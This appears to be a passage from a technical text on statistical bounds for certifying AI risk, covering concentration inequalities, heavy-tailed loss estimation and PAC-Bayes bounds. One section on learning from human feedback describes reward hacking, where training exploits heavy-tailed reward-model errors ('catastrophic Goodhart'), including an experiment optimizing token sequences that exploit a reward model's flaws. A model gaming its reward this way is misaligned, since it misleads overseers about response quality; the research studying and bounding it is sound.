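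Hoeffding's lemma, the bound behind Hoeffding's inequality, uses only the range of the losses. It states that $J(\lambda) \le \lambda^2/8$ for losses between 0 and 1. Because the exponential function is convex, $e^{-\lambda\ell}$ is never above the straight line between its values at $\ell = 0$ and $\ell = 1$, so $e^{-\lambda\ell} \le 1-\ell+\ell e^{-\lambda}$. Averaging both sides shows that no loss with mean $L$ has a larger $J$ than a coin with failure rate $L$. The second derivative of the coin's $J$ is the variance of another coin, with a lower failure rate that depends on $\lambda$. No coin has a variance above 1/4, and integrating 1/4 twice from zero gives $\lambda^2/8$. The resulting margin is $\sqrt{s/2}$, or 0.039.

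The variance alone provides no ceiling on $J$. A distribution with variance 0.01 can put a tiny probability on a huge value of $L-\ell$, which makes the average exponential as large as one likes. Cantelli's inequality therefore applies Markov's inequality to a square. For any $u > 0$, a shortfall $L-\hat L \ge a$ implies $(L-\hat L+u)^2 \ge (a+u)^2$, which has probability at most $(\sigma^2/n+u^2)/(a+u)^2$. The best choice, $u = \sigma^2/(na)$, gives

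$$P(L-\hat L\ge a) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+na^2}, \qquad\text{with margin}\qquad \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta n}}.$$

In the example, this margin is 0.014, well below the margin computed from the range. But it grows like $1/\sqrt{\delta}$, so when $\delta$ is one in a million it is 3.2, more than the largest possible loss. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, explain that the two-sided version, Chebyshev's inequality, is essentially the best possible bound for a sample mean if only the variance is known.

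Bernstein's inequality combines the two facts. Suppose that $L-\ell$ never exceeds $c$. The function $(e^x-x-1)/x^2$ increases with $x$, so at $x = \lambda(L-\ell)$ it is at most its value at $\lambda c$. Multiplying by $x^2$, averaging and using $\ln(1+y)\le y$ gives

$$J(\lambda) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{c^2}\left(e^{\lambda c}-\lambda c-1\right) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2\lambda^2}{2(1-\lambda c/3)},$$

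where the last step requires $\lambda < 3/c$. The middle expression is George Bennett's ceiling from 1962. The last one is Bernstein's, and it leads to the margin $\sqrt{2\sigma^2 s}+cs/3$. With $c = 1$, the margin is 0.0087. Hoeffding's inequality would need almost 20,000 tests to match it.

Knowing the variance helps most when the losses are moderate but similar to each other. A loss between 0 and 1 with mean $L$ has a variance of at most $L(1-L)$, so a low average already implies a low variance. When the average is low, an evaluator can therefore get most of the improvement without knowing the variance, by testing candidate values of $L$ against the coin's CGF.

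For losses without a maximum, evaluators usually assume that the tails belong to a particular class. *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) collects the common classes and works out which imply which. A variable is sub-Gaussian with variance factor $v$ if its CGF is at most $v\lambda^2/2$, which makes the margin $\sqrt{2vs}$. It is sub-gamma with scale $c$ if its CGF is at most $v\lambda^2/(2(1-c\lambda))$ for $\lambda < 1/c$, which adds $cs$ to the margin. The sub-exponential class instead bounds the CGF by that of an exponential distribution, and it differs from the sub-gamma class only in scale. Howard and colleagues also show that any variable whose CGF is finite for some positive $\lambda$ is sub-gamma with some constants.

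Calculating a margin requires the values of $v$ and $c$, which appear in the formulas, as well as the name of the class. More general results also require information beyond the class. *Concentration Inequalities for the Stochastic Optimization of Unbounded Objectives* (Birrell, 2025) allows many kinds of tails, but the user has to supply an upper bound on the exponential moments.

Finally, an evaluator might know the full CGF. A yes-or-no failure has a variance of 0.01 if the failure rate is 1.01% or 98.99%. The margin computed from the CGF is 0.0067 in the first case and 0.0087 in the second. Bernstein's margin, also 0.0087, is therefore almost exact for a system that nearly always fails, so no argument that uses only the range, the variance and the Chernoff method could improve it much.

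| What the evaluator knows | Ceiling on $J(\lambda)$ | Margin at $\delta$ = 5% | Margin at $\delta$ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | $\lambda^2/8$ | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Variance | none | 0.014 | 3.2 |
| Range and variance | $\sigma^2\lambda^2/(2(1-\lambda/3))$ | 0.0087 | 0.021 |
| Sub-gamma, $v = 0.01$, $c = 0.1$ | $v\lambda^2/(2(1-c\lambda))$ | 0.0080 | 0.018 |
| Sub-Gaussian, $v = 0.01$ | $v\lambda^2/2$ | 0.0077 | 0.017 |
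| Full CGF, failure rate 1.01% | exact | 0.0067 | 0.010 |

### Two tails for two purposes

A sample mean understates the risk when low losses are overrepresented, so these margins depend on the lower tail of the loss. If losses are never negative, a known second moment $\mathbb{E}[\ell^2]$ is enough to control that tail, even if the upper tail is so heavy that it has no CGF. The proof starts from the inequality $e^{-x}\le 1-x+x^2/2$ for $x\ge 0$. (Both sides equal 1 at zero, and the right side never has the smaller slope.) Setting $x=\lambda\ell$ and averaging gives

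$$\mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda\ell}] \;\le\; 1-\lambda L+\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\,\mathbb{E}[\ell^2] \;\le\; e^{-\lambda L+\lambda^2\mathbb{E}[\ell^2]/2}.$$

Multiplying by $e^{\lambda L}$ and taking logarithms gives $J(\lambda) \le \lambda^2\mathbb{E}[\ell^2]/2$. The margin is therefore $\sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}[\ell^2]\,s}$, a formula that doesn't include the maximum loss. In *Optimal binomial, Poisson, and normal left-tail domination*, Pinelis (2015) traces this result to earlier work with Utev and notes that it is apparently little known. Pinelis also derives tighter bounds by comparing the sum of the losses with binomial and Poisson variables.

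This ceiling works best when most losses are near zero. For yes-or-no failures at a rate of 1.01%, the second moment is 0.0101 and the margin is 0.0078. If the losses cluster around 0.5 with the same variance, the second moment is 0.26 and the margin is 0.039, which is no better than the margin from the range alone.

The second moment also contains information about the upper tail. In the earlier example, one output in a million has a loss of 50,000 and the rest have none. The system's risk is 0.05, but its second moment is 2,500, so the margin after 1,000 tests is 3.9. The bound is valid because the evaluator accounted for the large losses in advance.

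The upper tail matters for other purposes, such as estimating how much harm a system might do in its next 1,000 episodes. Knowing the risk helps little with such an estimate. *Sharp small-deviation inequalities for sums of independent nonnegative random variables* (2026) considers $n$ independent losses that are never negative and have means of at most 1. Their total stays less than $t\ge 1$ above its expectation with probability at least $(1-\frac{1}{n+t})^n$, and this bound cannot be improved. At $t = 1$, it is just over $1/e$, or 37%, as Uriel Feige conjectured in 2004.

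For 95% confidence over 1,000 episodes with a mean loss of 1 per episode, $t$ must be about 18,500, so the total loss to allow for is 19.5 times the expected total. Markov's inequality, which doesn't assume independence, gives a factor of 20. The worst case is a system that usually does no harm but occasionally causes a loss of about 19,500 in a single episode.

Doing much better requires a limit on the upper tail. The relevant CGF is $\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda(\ell-L)}]$, which may be infinite for every positive $\lambda$. For example, if the probability of a loss above $t$ is $t^{-3}$ for $t \ge 1$, the variance is finite, but $e^{\lambda(\ell-L)}$ grows faster than the probability shrinks, so its mean is infinite. The Chernoff bound then gives no information about the upper tail.

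### Estimating the mean of heavy-tailed losses

A heavy upper tail also makes the sample mean a poor estimate at high confidence. If losses are never negative, the errors are mostly false alarms, because one very large loss can make an acceptable system look dangerous. If losses can be negative, as with an agent's trading results, the error can go either way.

One remedy is truncation, which replaces every loss above some level $B$ with $B$. The truncated losses are bounded, but the evaluator must add back the expected amount removed. This is at most $\mathbb{E}[\ell^2]/(4B)$, because $\ell - B$ never exceeds $\ell^2/(4B)$. Lugosi and Mendelson analyze a version that uses half of the sample to choose the truncation levels and averages the truncated losses in the other half. Their version also works when some of the data has been deliberately corrupted.

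The median-of-means estimator splits the losses into $k$ blocks of equal size $m$, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average is within $2\sigma/\sqrt{m}$ of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further off than this only if at least half of the block averages are, which has probability at most $e^{-k/8}$ by Hoeffding's inequality. With $k$ at about $8\ln(1/\delta)$, the margin is $\sigma\sqrt{32\ln(1/\delta)/n}$.

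In the example, this is 0.031, worse than Cantelli's 0.014. But it grows only slowly as $\delta$ shrinks, and it is better than Cantelli's when $\delta$ is below about 0.6%. When $\delta$ is one in a million, it is 0.066, compared with 3.2 for Cantelli's.

Olivier Catoni introduced a more accurate estimator in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (2010). The sample mean is the value $y$ at which the differences $\ell_i-y$ sum to zero. Catoni's estimator first passes each difference, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, through a function that is almost linear near zero but grows only logarithmically further out, so extreme losses count for less. With a suitable $\alpha$, the margin is

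$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n-2\ln(1/\delta)}}.$$

This is 0.0078 in the example, almost the same as for normally distributed losses, and it doesn't require a known range. So Cantelli's margin is larger because it uses the sample mean, not because only the variance is known. Lugosi and Mendelson note that the constant $\sqrt{2}$ is the best possible.

Choosing $\alpha$ requires knowing an upper limit on the variance. *Bandits with heavy tail* (2012), which uses the estimator to choose among options with uncertain payoffs, assumes such a limit is known. Catoni points out that estimating the variance in the same way requires knowing the kurtosis, which depends on the fourth moment, so the evaluator would still need outside knowledge. The evaluator also has to fix the confidence level before computing the estimate. Lugosi and Mendelson reproduce a proof that no single estimator has margins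 of this form at both moderate and very high confidence for every distribution with a finite variance.

A bound is still possible even if the variance is infinite, as long as a lower moment is finite. In *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025) assume that non-negative losses satisfy $\mathbb{E}[\ell^{1+\varepsilon}]\le\kappa^{1+\varepsilon}$ for some known $\kappa$ and some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. They show that the risk exceeds the surrogate $M_\lambda$ from the Chernoff derivation by at most $\lambda^\varepsilon\kappa^{1+\varepsilon}$. That gap equals $J(\lambda)/\lambda$, so their result is equivalent to the upper bound $J(\lambda)\le(\lambda\kappa)^{1+\varepsilon}$ on the CGF.

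Putting this ceiling into the Chernoff formula gives a margin for the ordinary sample mean that shrinks like $n^{-\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}$. Halving the margin takes four times as many tests at $\varepsilon = 1$, eight times as many at $\varepsilon = 1/2$ and about 2,000 times as many at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Lugosi and Mendelson show that no estimator achieves a better rate when only such a moment is known.

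### Heavy-tailed rewards in learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to produce responses that score highly on a reward model, which predicts human preferences. The reward model makes mistakes, so developers also penalize the language model for moving too far from its original behavior, usually measured by KL divergence. The upper tail of the reward distribution matters even if high rewards are rare at first, because training makes high-reward responses more likely.

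In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study rewards with sub-Weibull tails. The probability that such a reward exceeds $t$ in absolute value is at most $2e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$ for some scale $K$. The case $\theta=2$ is sub-Gaussian and $\theta=1$ is sub-exponential. When $\theta<1$, the CGF may be infinite, in which case a limit on the KL divergence no longer limits the average reward. Kwa and coauthors named this problem "catastrophic Goodhart" in 2024.

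For example, suppose that $\theta = 1/2$ and that rewards above one million have a probability of $e^{-1000}$ under the original model. Training that moves 0.01% of the probability onto those responses adds at least 100 to the average reward, but the KL divergence is only about 0.1 nats, because it weights the logarithm of the probability ratio, about 991, by the new probability of 0.0001. With thinner tails, such extreme rewards would be much less probable under the original model, so the same shift would require a far larger KL divergence.

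Zhang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence $D_\alpha$, which raises the probability ratio to a power $\alpha>1$ before averaging. For the shift just described, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 980 nats. They prove that the average reward can rise by at most

$$C\left(2^{1/\theta}\,(D_\alpha+c_{\alpha,\theta})^{1/\theta}+2\right),$$

where $C$ is the scale of the centered reward and $c_{\alpha,\theta}$ depends only on $\alpha$ and $\theta$. The formula still requires knowing $C$ and $\theta$. It allows an increase of at least $2C$ even if the model has not changed at all, so it is more useful for showing that the reward cannot grow without limit than for calculating a realistic margin. It also limits only the score from the reward model, which may differ from the actual quality of the responses.

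Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the scores of a small reward model and checked the results with a stronger reward model. Common open-source reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the researchers made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their sign. With the KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. That score typically rose and leveled off with Rényi penalties.

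A second experiment, which trained a model to find token sequences that exploit flaws in a reward model, produced a similar contrast without artificial powers. However, both experiments used the same penalty coefficient for all divergences, and the Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty.

### What a sample can refute

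Observing 1,000 losses between 0 and 1 does not establish the assumption that all losses lie in that range, because the sample may have missed rare larger ones. Wu and Zhang (2017), in *Distribution-dependent concentration inequalities for tighter generalization bounds*, relax this assumption by requiring only a known probability that losses stay within their range. Their inequalities compare the sample with averages inside the range, so an evaluator still needs a separate limit on the losses outside it.

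An assumed second moment is similarly easier to refute than to confirm. If $\mathbb{E}[\ell^2]$ is at most $M$, Markov's inequality implies that the average squared loss in the sample reaches $20M$ with probability at most 5%, so an average that large is evidence against the assumption. But suppose the evaluator assumes a second moment of 0.01 when one request in 1,000 causes a loss of 50 and the rest cause none. The true second moment is 2.5. A sample of 1,000 tests will show no loss 37% of the time, and the evaluator will then certify a risk of at most 0.008 when the true risk is 0.05.

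Wrong assumptions about common losses are easier to notice. A system that fails 10% of the time has a variance of 0.09. If an evaluator assumes a variance of 0.01, Bernstein's bound is false about 19% of the time instead of at most 5%. However, about 100 of the 1,000 tests will fail, which makes the mistake obvious.

No finite sample can refute the claim that losses are sub-Gaussian unless the claim specifies a variance factor, since a large enough factor is compatible with any set of observations. A specific factor can be tested. If the factor is 0.01, the chance that any of 1,000 losses exceeds the mean by 0.6 or more is at most one in 65,000, so one such loss is strong evidence against that factor. A claim that specifies the full cumulant generating function (CGF) can be tested in more ways, but a sample still can't refute what the claim implies about losses too rare to appear in it.

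Sometimes the developer can make an assumption true by design. A yes-or-no label or a harm score from 0 to 10 has a known range because the evaluator defines the possible values. For financial losses, a payment limit that the agent cannot change caps each transaction, but the total loss in an episode is bounded only if the number of transactions is also limited.

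## What changes when the model was trained on the same data?

A model's loss on its own training data tends to understate its risk, because training selects for low loss on those examples. A developer can still derive a valid bound from the training data, but the margin has to account for every other model training could have produced. The bound also requires a ceiling on the CGF for many models instead of one. In an example below, a model that fails on 2% of its 10,000 training examples gets an upper limit of 6.3% on its risk, while the same result on 10,000 fresh tests would give 2.4%.

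### The price of choosing

Suppose that 1,000 candidate models each have a true failure rate of 5% and fail independently of each other. Each has a 0.6% chance of completing 100 tests without a failure, but the chance that at least one does is 99.7%. A developer who picks the model with the fewest failures will almost certainly see none. That result would normally support an upper limit of 3.0% on the failure rate, but the chosen model's true rate is still 5%.

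A model $\theta$ has risk $L(\theta)$, empirical risk $\hat L(\theta)$ and CGF $J_\theta$. The Chernoff argument multiplies one factor per example, which requires the $n$ losses to be independent. They are independent for a fixed $\theta$, but a model trained on these examples depends on all of them, so its loss on any one example also depends on the others.

The simplest repair is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the data flatter a given model by $a$ or more to $e^{-2na^2}$. With $M$ models, the probability that the data flatter any of them this much is at most $Me^{-2na^2}$. Hence, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the class satisfies

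$$L(\theta) \;\le\; \hat L(\theta) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Since the bound covers all $M$ models at once, it holds for whichever one the developer picks. Alquier attributes the $\ln M$ term to having to learn which predictor is best. For 1,000 models, 100 examples and $\delta = 5\%$, the margin rises from 12 to 22 percentage points.

The developer can divide $\delta$ unequally among the models. If model $\theta$ is assigned a share $\pi(\theta)$ before the developer sees the data, and the shares sum to one, then $\ln(1/\pi(\theta))$ replaces $\ln M$. The developer can therefore give a larger share, and so a smaller margin, to a model that seems promising in advance. With equal shares, the margin can be too large to be useful. For a network with 1.8 million 32-bit parameters, $\ln M$ is about 40 million, so the margin with 50,000 examples is 20, which is uninformative because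 the loss cannot exceed 1. If the parameters are real-valued, $M$ is infinite.

### Distributions over models

PAC-Bayes bounds, which go back to work by John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson in 1997 and David McAllester in 1998, extend the union bound to infinite classes. Training now returns a probability distribution $\rho$ over models, such as a normal distribution centered on the trained weights. The developer compares $\rho$ with a distribution $\pi$ chosen before seeing the data. Researchers call $\rho$ the posterior and $\pi$ the prior, although neither has to come from Bayes' rule. The bound limits $\mathbb{E}_\rho L$, the average risk of models drawn from $\rho$.

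The key step is the change-of-measure inequality of Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. For any function $h$ of the model with a finite $\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^h]$, and for every $\rho$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[h] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi) + \ln\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{h}].$$

To prove it, define a new distribution $\pi_h(\theta) = \pi(\theta)e^{h(\theta)}/\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^h]$, which shifts the prior toward models with a high $h$. The definition of the KL divergence gives

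$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi_h) = \mathbb{E}_\rho\!\left[\ln\frac{\rho}{\pi}-h+\ln\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^h]\right] = \mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)-\mathbb{E}_\rho[h]+\ln\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^h].$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least zero, which is the inequality. (If $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)$ is infinite, there is nothing to prove.)

Now set $h(\theta) = \lambda n(L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta))$ for a fixed $\lambda > 0$. The term $\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^h]$ depends on the data but not on $\rho$. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds its own expectation by a factor of $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Dividing by $\lambda n$ gives the general theorem that Pascal Germain and Pierre Alquier, each with coauthors, published in 2016. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $\rho$ simultaneously,

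$$\mathbb{E}_\rho L \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\rho\hat L + \frac{1}{\lambda n}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{f(\lambda)}{\delta}\right],\qquad f(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\!\left[e^{\lambda n(L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta))}\right].$$

The developer can calculate everything on the right except $f(\lambda)$, which is an exponential moment under the unknown distribution, so this is an oracle bound. Because the prior does not depend on the data, the developer can treat each model as fixed when averaging over the data. The Chernoff factorization then applies again and gives $f(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{nJ_\theta(\lambda)}]$.

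If some known function $\psi$ satisfies $J_\theta(\lambda)\le\psi(\lambda)$ for every model, then $f(\lambda)\le e^{n\psi(\lambda)}$ and the margin becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda n}+\frac{\psi(\lambda)}{\lambda}.$$

For losses between 0 and 1, $\psi(\lambda)=\lambda^2/8$ makes the bound distribution-free. For non-negative losses without a maximum, *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) uses $\psi(\lambda)=M\lambda^2/2$, where $M$ is now an upper bound on the second moment of every model's loss.

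### Choosing λ after training

The best $\lambda$ in this margin depends on $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)$, which the developer learns only after training, but the theorem requires fixing $\lambda$ before seeing the data. The bounds for different values of $\lambda$ fail on different samples, so choosing $\lambda$ afterwards creates the same selection problem as choosing a model after seeing the data. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023) point out in *More PAC-Bayes bounds* that two earlier papers on sub-Gaussian losses contain this mistake.

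Their own solution is to round the KL divergence up to a whole number $k$, work out the best $\lambda$ for each $k$ from 1 to $n$ in advance, and apply a union bound over the $n$ cases. If the KL divergence is at most $n$, the margin is

$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\frac{\psi(\lambda)+s}{\lambda},\qquad s=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(en/\delta)}{n}.$$

This is the earlier Chernoff margin with a larger $s$ and no parameter left to choose. Another version works for any KL divergence and replaces the numerator of $s$ with $1.1\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(10e\pi^2/\delta)$, which does not grow with $n$.

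Casado, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bounds for unbounded losses*, optimize $\lambda$ exactly and also drop the requirement of a common ceiling. Suppose the $n$ examples are i.i.d., the losses are non-negative and the prior does not depend on the data. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $\rho$ with a finite average risk simultaneously,

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho L \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\rho\hat L+\inf_{\lambda>0}\left\{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(n/\delta)}{\lambda(n-1)}+\frac{\mathbb{E}_\rho[J_\theta(\lambda)]}{\lambda}\right\}.$$

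The proof applies the change of measure to the rate function of the gap instead of the gap itself. Let $I_\theta$ be the rate function of model $\theta$, and let $g_\theta = L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta)$. By the Chernoff bound, $nI_\theta(g_\theta)$ reaches a level $c$ with probability at most $e^{-c}$, whatever the distribution of the losses. It follows that $e^{(n-1)I_\theta(g_\theta)}$ reaches $t\ge1$ with probability at most $t^{-n/(n-1)}$, and integrating over $t$ shows that its expectation is at most $n$. (With $n$ in place of $n-1$ in the exponent, the integral would be infinite.) Setting $h(\theta)=(n-1)I_\theta(g_\theta)$ and using Markov's inequality as before gives

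$$(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[I_\theta(g_\theta)] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{n}{\delta}.$$

By definition, $I_\theta(g_\theta)\ge\lambda g_\theta-J_\theta(\lambda)$ for every $\lambda$. Substituting this and solving for $\mathbb{E}_\rho[g_\theta]$ completes the proof. $\lambda$ enters only after the probabilistic step, so the developer can pick the best value for the data at hand. Allowing this choice adds the term $\ln n$, which is 9.2 nats for 10,000 examples. A union bound over a well-chosen grid of values can reduce this to about $\ln\ln n$, but the grid may miss the best $\lambda$.

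The theorem of Casado and colleagues is still an oracle bound, but its unknown term is an ordinary average over the posterior, whereas $f(\lambda)$ is an exponential average over the prior. Suppose $n = 10{,}000$ and almost every model has $J_\theta(\lambda)$ near zero, but one model with a prior probability of one in a million has $J_\theta(\lambda)=0.01$. That model alone raises $\ln f(\lambda)$ to 86 nats, even if training rules it out. In their theorem, it counts only in proportion to its posterior probability.

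### Comparing training loss with risk

These margins all limit the difference between risk and training loss. For yes-or-no failures, it is better to stop one step earlier, at the inequality for $\mathbb{E}_\rho[I_\theta(g_\theta)]$. There, $I_\theta(g_\theta)$ is the KL divergence between two coins, which is convex, so the inequality also holds for the average rates:

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(n/\delta)}{n-1},\qquad q=\mathbb{E}_\rho\hat L,\quad p=\mathbb{E}_\rho L.$$

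The developer solves numerically for the largest $p$ that satisfies it. As with fresh tests, this requires no knowledge of the CGF.

Hellström and Guedj (2023), in *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds*, asked which measure of discrepancy gives the tightest bound in general. They assume that a known family of distributions dominates the losses, meaning that $\mathbb{E}[e^{t\ell}]$ for each model is at most the corresponding value for the family member with the same mean. A comparator is a convex function $\Delta(q,p)$ of training loss and risk, and it leads to the bound

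$$\Delta(\mathbb{E}_\rho\hat L,\mathbb{E}_\rho L) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(\Upsilon_\Delta/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $\Upsilon_\Delta$ is the largest value, over all means $p$, of $\mathbb{E}[e^{n\Delta(\bar x,p)}]$, where $\bar x$ is the average of $n$ draws from the family member with mean $p$. The best comparator is the family's Cramér function, $\Delta^*(q,p)=\sup_t\,(tq-\Psi_p(t))$, where $\Psi_p(t)$ is the logarithm of $\mathbb{E}[e^{tx}]$ for a single draw $x$ from that member.

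This holds because a convex function is the upper envelope of its tangent lines. If the line $tq-b$ lies below $\Delta(q,p)$ for every $q$, then $\Upsilon_\Delta$ is at least $e^{n(\Psi_p(t)-b)}$. Rearranging gives $tq-b\le tq-\Psi_p(t)+\frac1n\ln\Upsilon_\Delta$, and taking the supremum of each side over all such lines shows that $\Delta$ exceeds $\Delta^*$ by at most $\frac1n\ln\Upsilon_\Delta$. The bound that uses $\Delta^*$ without the $\Upsilon$ term therefore excludes every risk that the bound using $\Delta$ excludes.

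That version with $\Delta^*$ is valid for bounds on the average over all training sets, so the Cramér function is optimal for them. For PAC-Bayes bounds, nobody had proved it valid without an extra logarithmic term, so the Cramér function is optimal only up to that term. The proof by Casado and colleagues shows that $\ln n$ is enough if $n-1$ replaces $n$ in the denominator. Hellström and Guedj describe it as an open question whether a constant could replace the logarithmic term.

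| Dominating family | Best comparator $\Delta^*(q,p)$ | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Coins (any loss between 0 and 1) | $q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ | the range |
| Normal | $(q-p)^2/(2\sigma^2)$ | $\sigma^2$ |
| Poisson | $p-q+q\ln\frac{q}{p}$ | only that the family dominates |
| Gamma | $k\left(\frac{q}{p}-1-\ln\frac{q}{p}\right)$ | the shape $k$ |

The gamma comparator requires the developer to know less than earlier bounds for this case did. Those bounds used the difference between risk and training loss, and they required the developer to know both parameters of the gamma distribution. Knowing both parameters already implies a limit on the risk.

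Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, the KL divergence is 200 nats and $\delta=5\%$. Then $(200+\ln 200{,}000)/9{,}999$ is 0.0212. If models from the posterior fail on 2% of the training examples on average, the bound with the coin comparator is 6.3%. The bound with Hoeffding's ceiling and the plain difference is $2\%+\sqrt{0.0212/2}$, or 12.3%. A refinement by Andreas Maurer replaces $\ln n$ with $\ln(2\sqrt n)$ and $n-1$ with $n$, but it also gives 6.3%, because the logarithmic term hardly matters here. Nearly all of the gap between 6.3% and the 2.4% from fresh tests comes from the KL divergence.

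Suppose the loss is sub-Gaussian with variance factor $\sigma^2=1$ and the average training loss is 0.30. The margin is then $\sqrt{2\times0.0212}$, or 0.21, so the risk is at most 0.51. With a fixed model and fresh tests, the margin would be 0.024.

### Ceilings that differ between models

A single variance factor for a whole class of neural networks must be large enough for the network whose loss varies most. Casado and colleagues trained the same 1.8-million-parameter network in several ways on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. They measured the spread of the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct category.

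| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Variance of log-loss | Norm of the weights | Mean squared input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a penalty on large weights | 100% | 86.6% | 2.21 | 200 | 519 |
| Trained without a penalty | 99.9% | 84.3% | 3.58 | 304 | 839 |
| Trained on shuffled labels | 100% | 10.1% | 12.6 | 311 | 4,112 |
| All weights set to zero | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

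A sub-Gaussian variance factor is never smaller than the variance, so a common factor must be at least 12.6. For the network in the first row, the second-moment ceiling gives a factor of 2.45. Using the common factor would therefore more than double that network's margin, only to cover another network that no one would deploy. *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2023) reduces the problem by letting the constant depend on how widely the prior spreads the weights.

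The posterior average in the theorem of Casado and colleagues allows a separate ceiling $\psi(\theta,\lambda)$ for each model. For sub-Gaussian losses with factor $\sigma^2(\theta)$, the margin becomes

$$\sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[\sigma^2(\theta)]\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(n/\delta)}{n-1}}.$$

If the developer knows only second moments, $\mathbb{E}[\ell^2]$ can replace $\sigma^2(\theta)$. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues derive a different bound for that case, whose variance-like factor is two thirds of the sum of the average squared training loss, twice the second moment, and one. When the average squared training loss is close to the second moment, their factor is larger, at about $2\,\mathbb{E}[\ell^2]+2/3$ instead of $2\,\mathbb{E}[\ell^2]$. However, their approach also extends to some data that are not i.i.d.

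Separate ceilings also change which models a developer should prefer. For a fixed $\lambda$, the posterior that minimizes the bound is proportional to

$$\pi(\theta)\,\exp\!\left\{-(n-1)\left[\lambda\hat L(\theta)+\psi(\theta,\lambda)\right]\right\}.$$

Its most probable model minimizes the sum of the training loss, $\psi(\theta,\lambda)/\lambda$, and a term from the prior. Such an added penalty is called a regularizer, and two common ones arise this way.

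The first is a penalty on large weights. Suppose that moving the weights by a distance $r$ changes the loss on any example by at most $\sqrt M r$, and that a network with all weights at zero has the same loss on every example. Then the losses of model $\theta$ lie within $\sqrt M\|\theta\|$ of that constant. Hoeffding's lemma for an interval of width $2\sqrt M\|\theta\|$ gives the ceiling $M\lambda^2\|\theta\|^2/2$, so the regularizer is proportional to the squared norm of the weights. (Casado and colleagues print a ceiling four times as large, but their final margin matches this one.)

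The second penalizes networks whose loss changes quickly when the input changes slightly. It follows from the assumption that

$$J_\theta(\lambda)\;\le\;\frac{C\lambda^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla_x\ell\|^2$$

for some constant $C$, where $\nabla_x\ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Inequalities of this type, called log-Sobolev inequalities, hold if the inputs have a normal distribution, for example. Casado and colleagues found that $C\approx0.005$ was enough for their three trained networks. But the bound needs the assumption for every model in the class, which three networks cannot establish.

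These results are better at explaining why the penalties help than at certifying a particular network. With 50,000 examples, a KL divergence of 500 nats, a weight norm of 200 and $M=1$, the norm bound gives a margin of about 29, while the test log-loss of the network in the first row is 0.49. $M$ would have to be tens of thousands of times smaller for the margin to be useful.

### Guarantees for robots

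An early safety application, *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018), came from robotics. It treats each environment, such as an arrangement of obstacles or an object to grasp, as one training example. The model is a control policy that turns sensor readings into actions, and the loss measures, from 0 to 1, how badly the policy performs in that environment. The theorem then applies unchanged, provided that training and future environments are independent draws from the same distribution. The developer has to run or simulate policies in the sampled environments but doesn't need to describe the distribution.

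Their algorithm searches for the distribution over policies that minimizes the bound with the plain difference, which is easier to optimize. It then reports the tighter limit from the coin comparator. For neural networks, the algorithm cannot calculate the average cost over all policies exactly, so it samples policies and adds a second margin for the sampling error.

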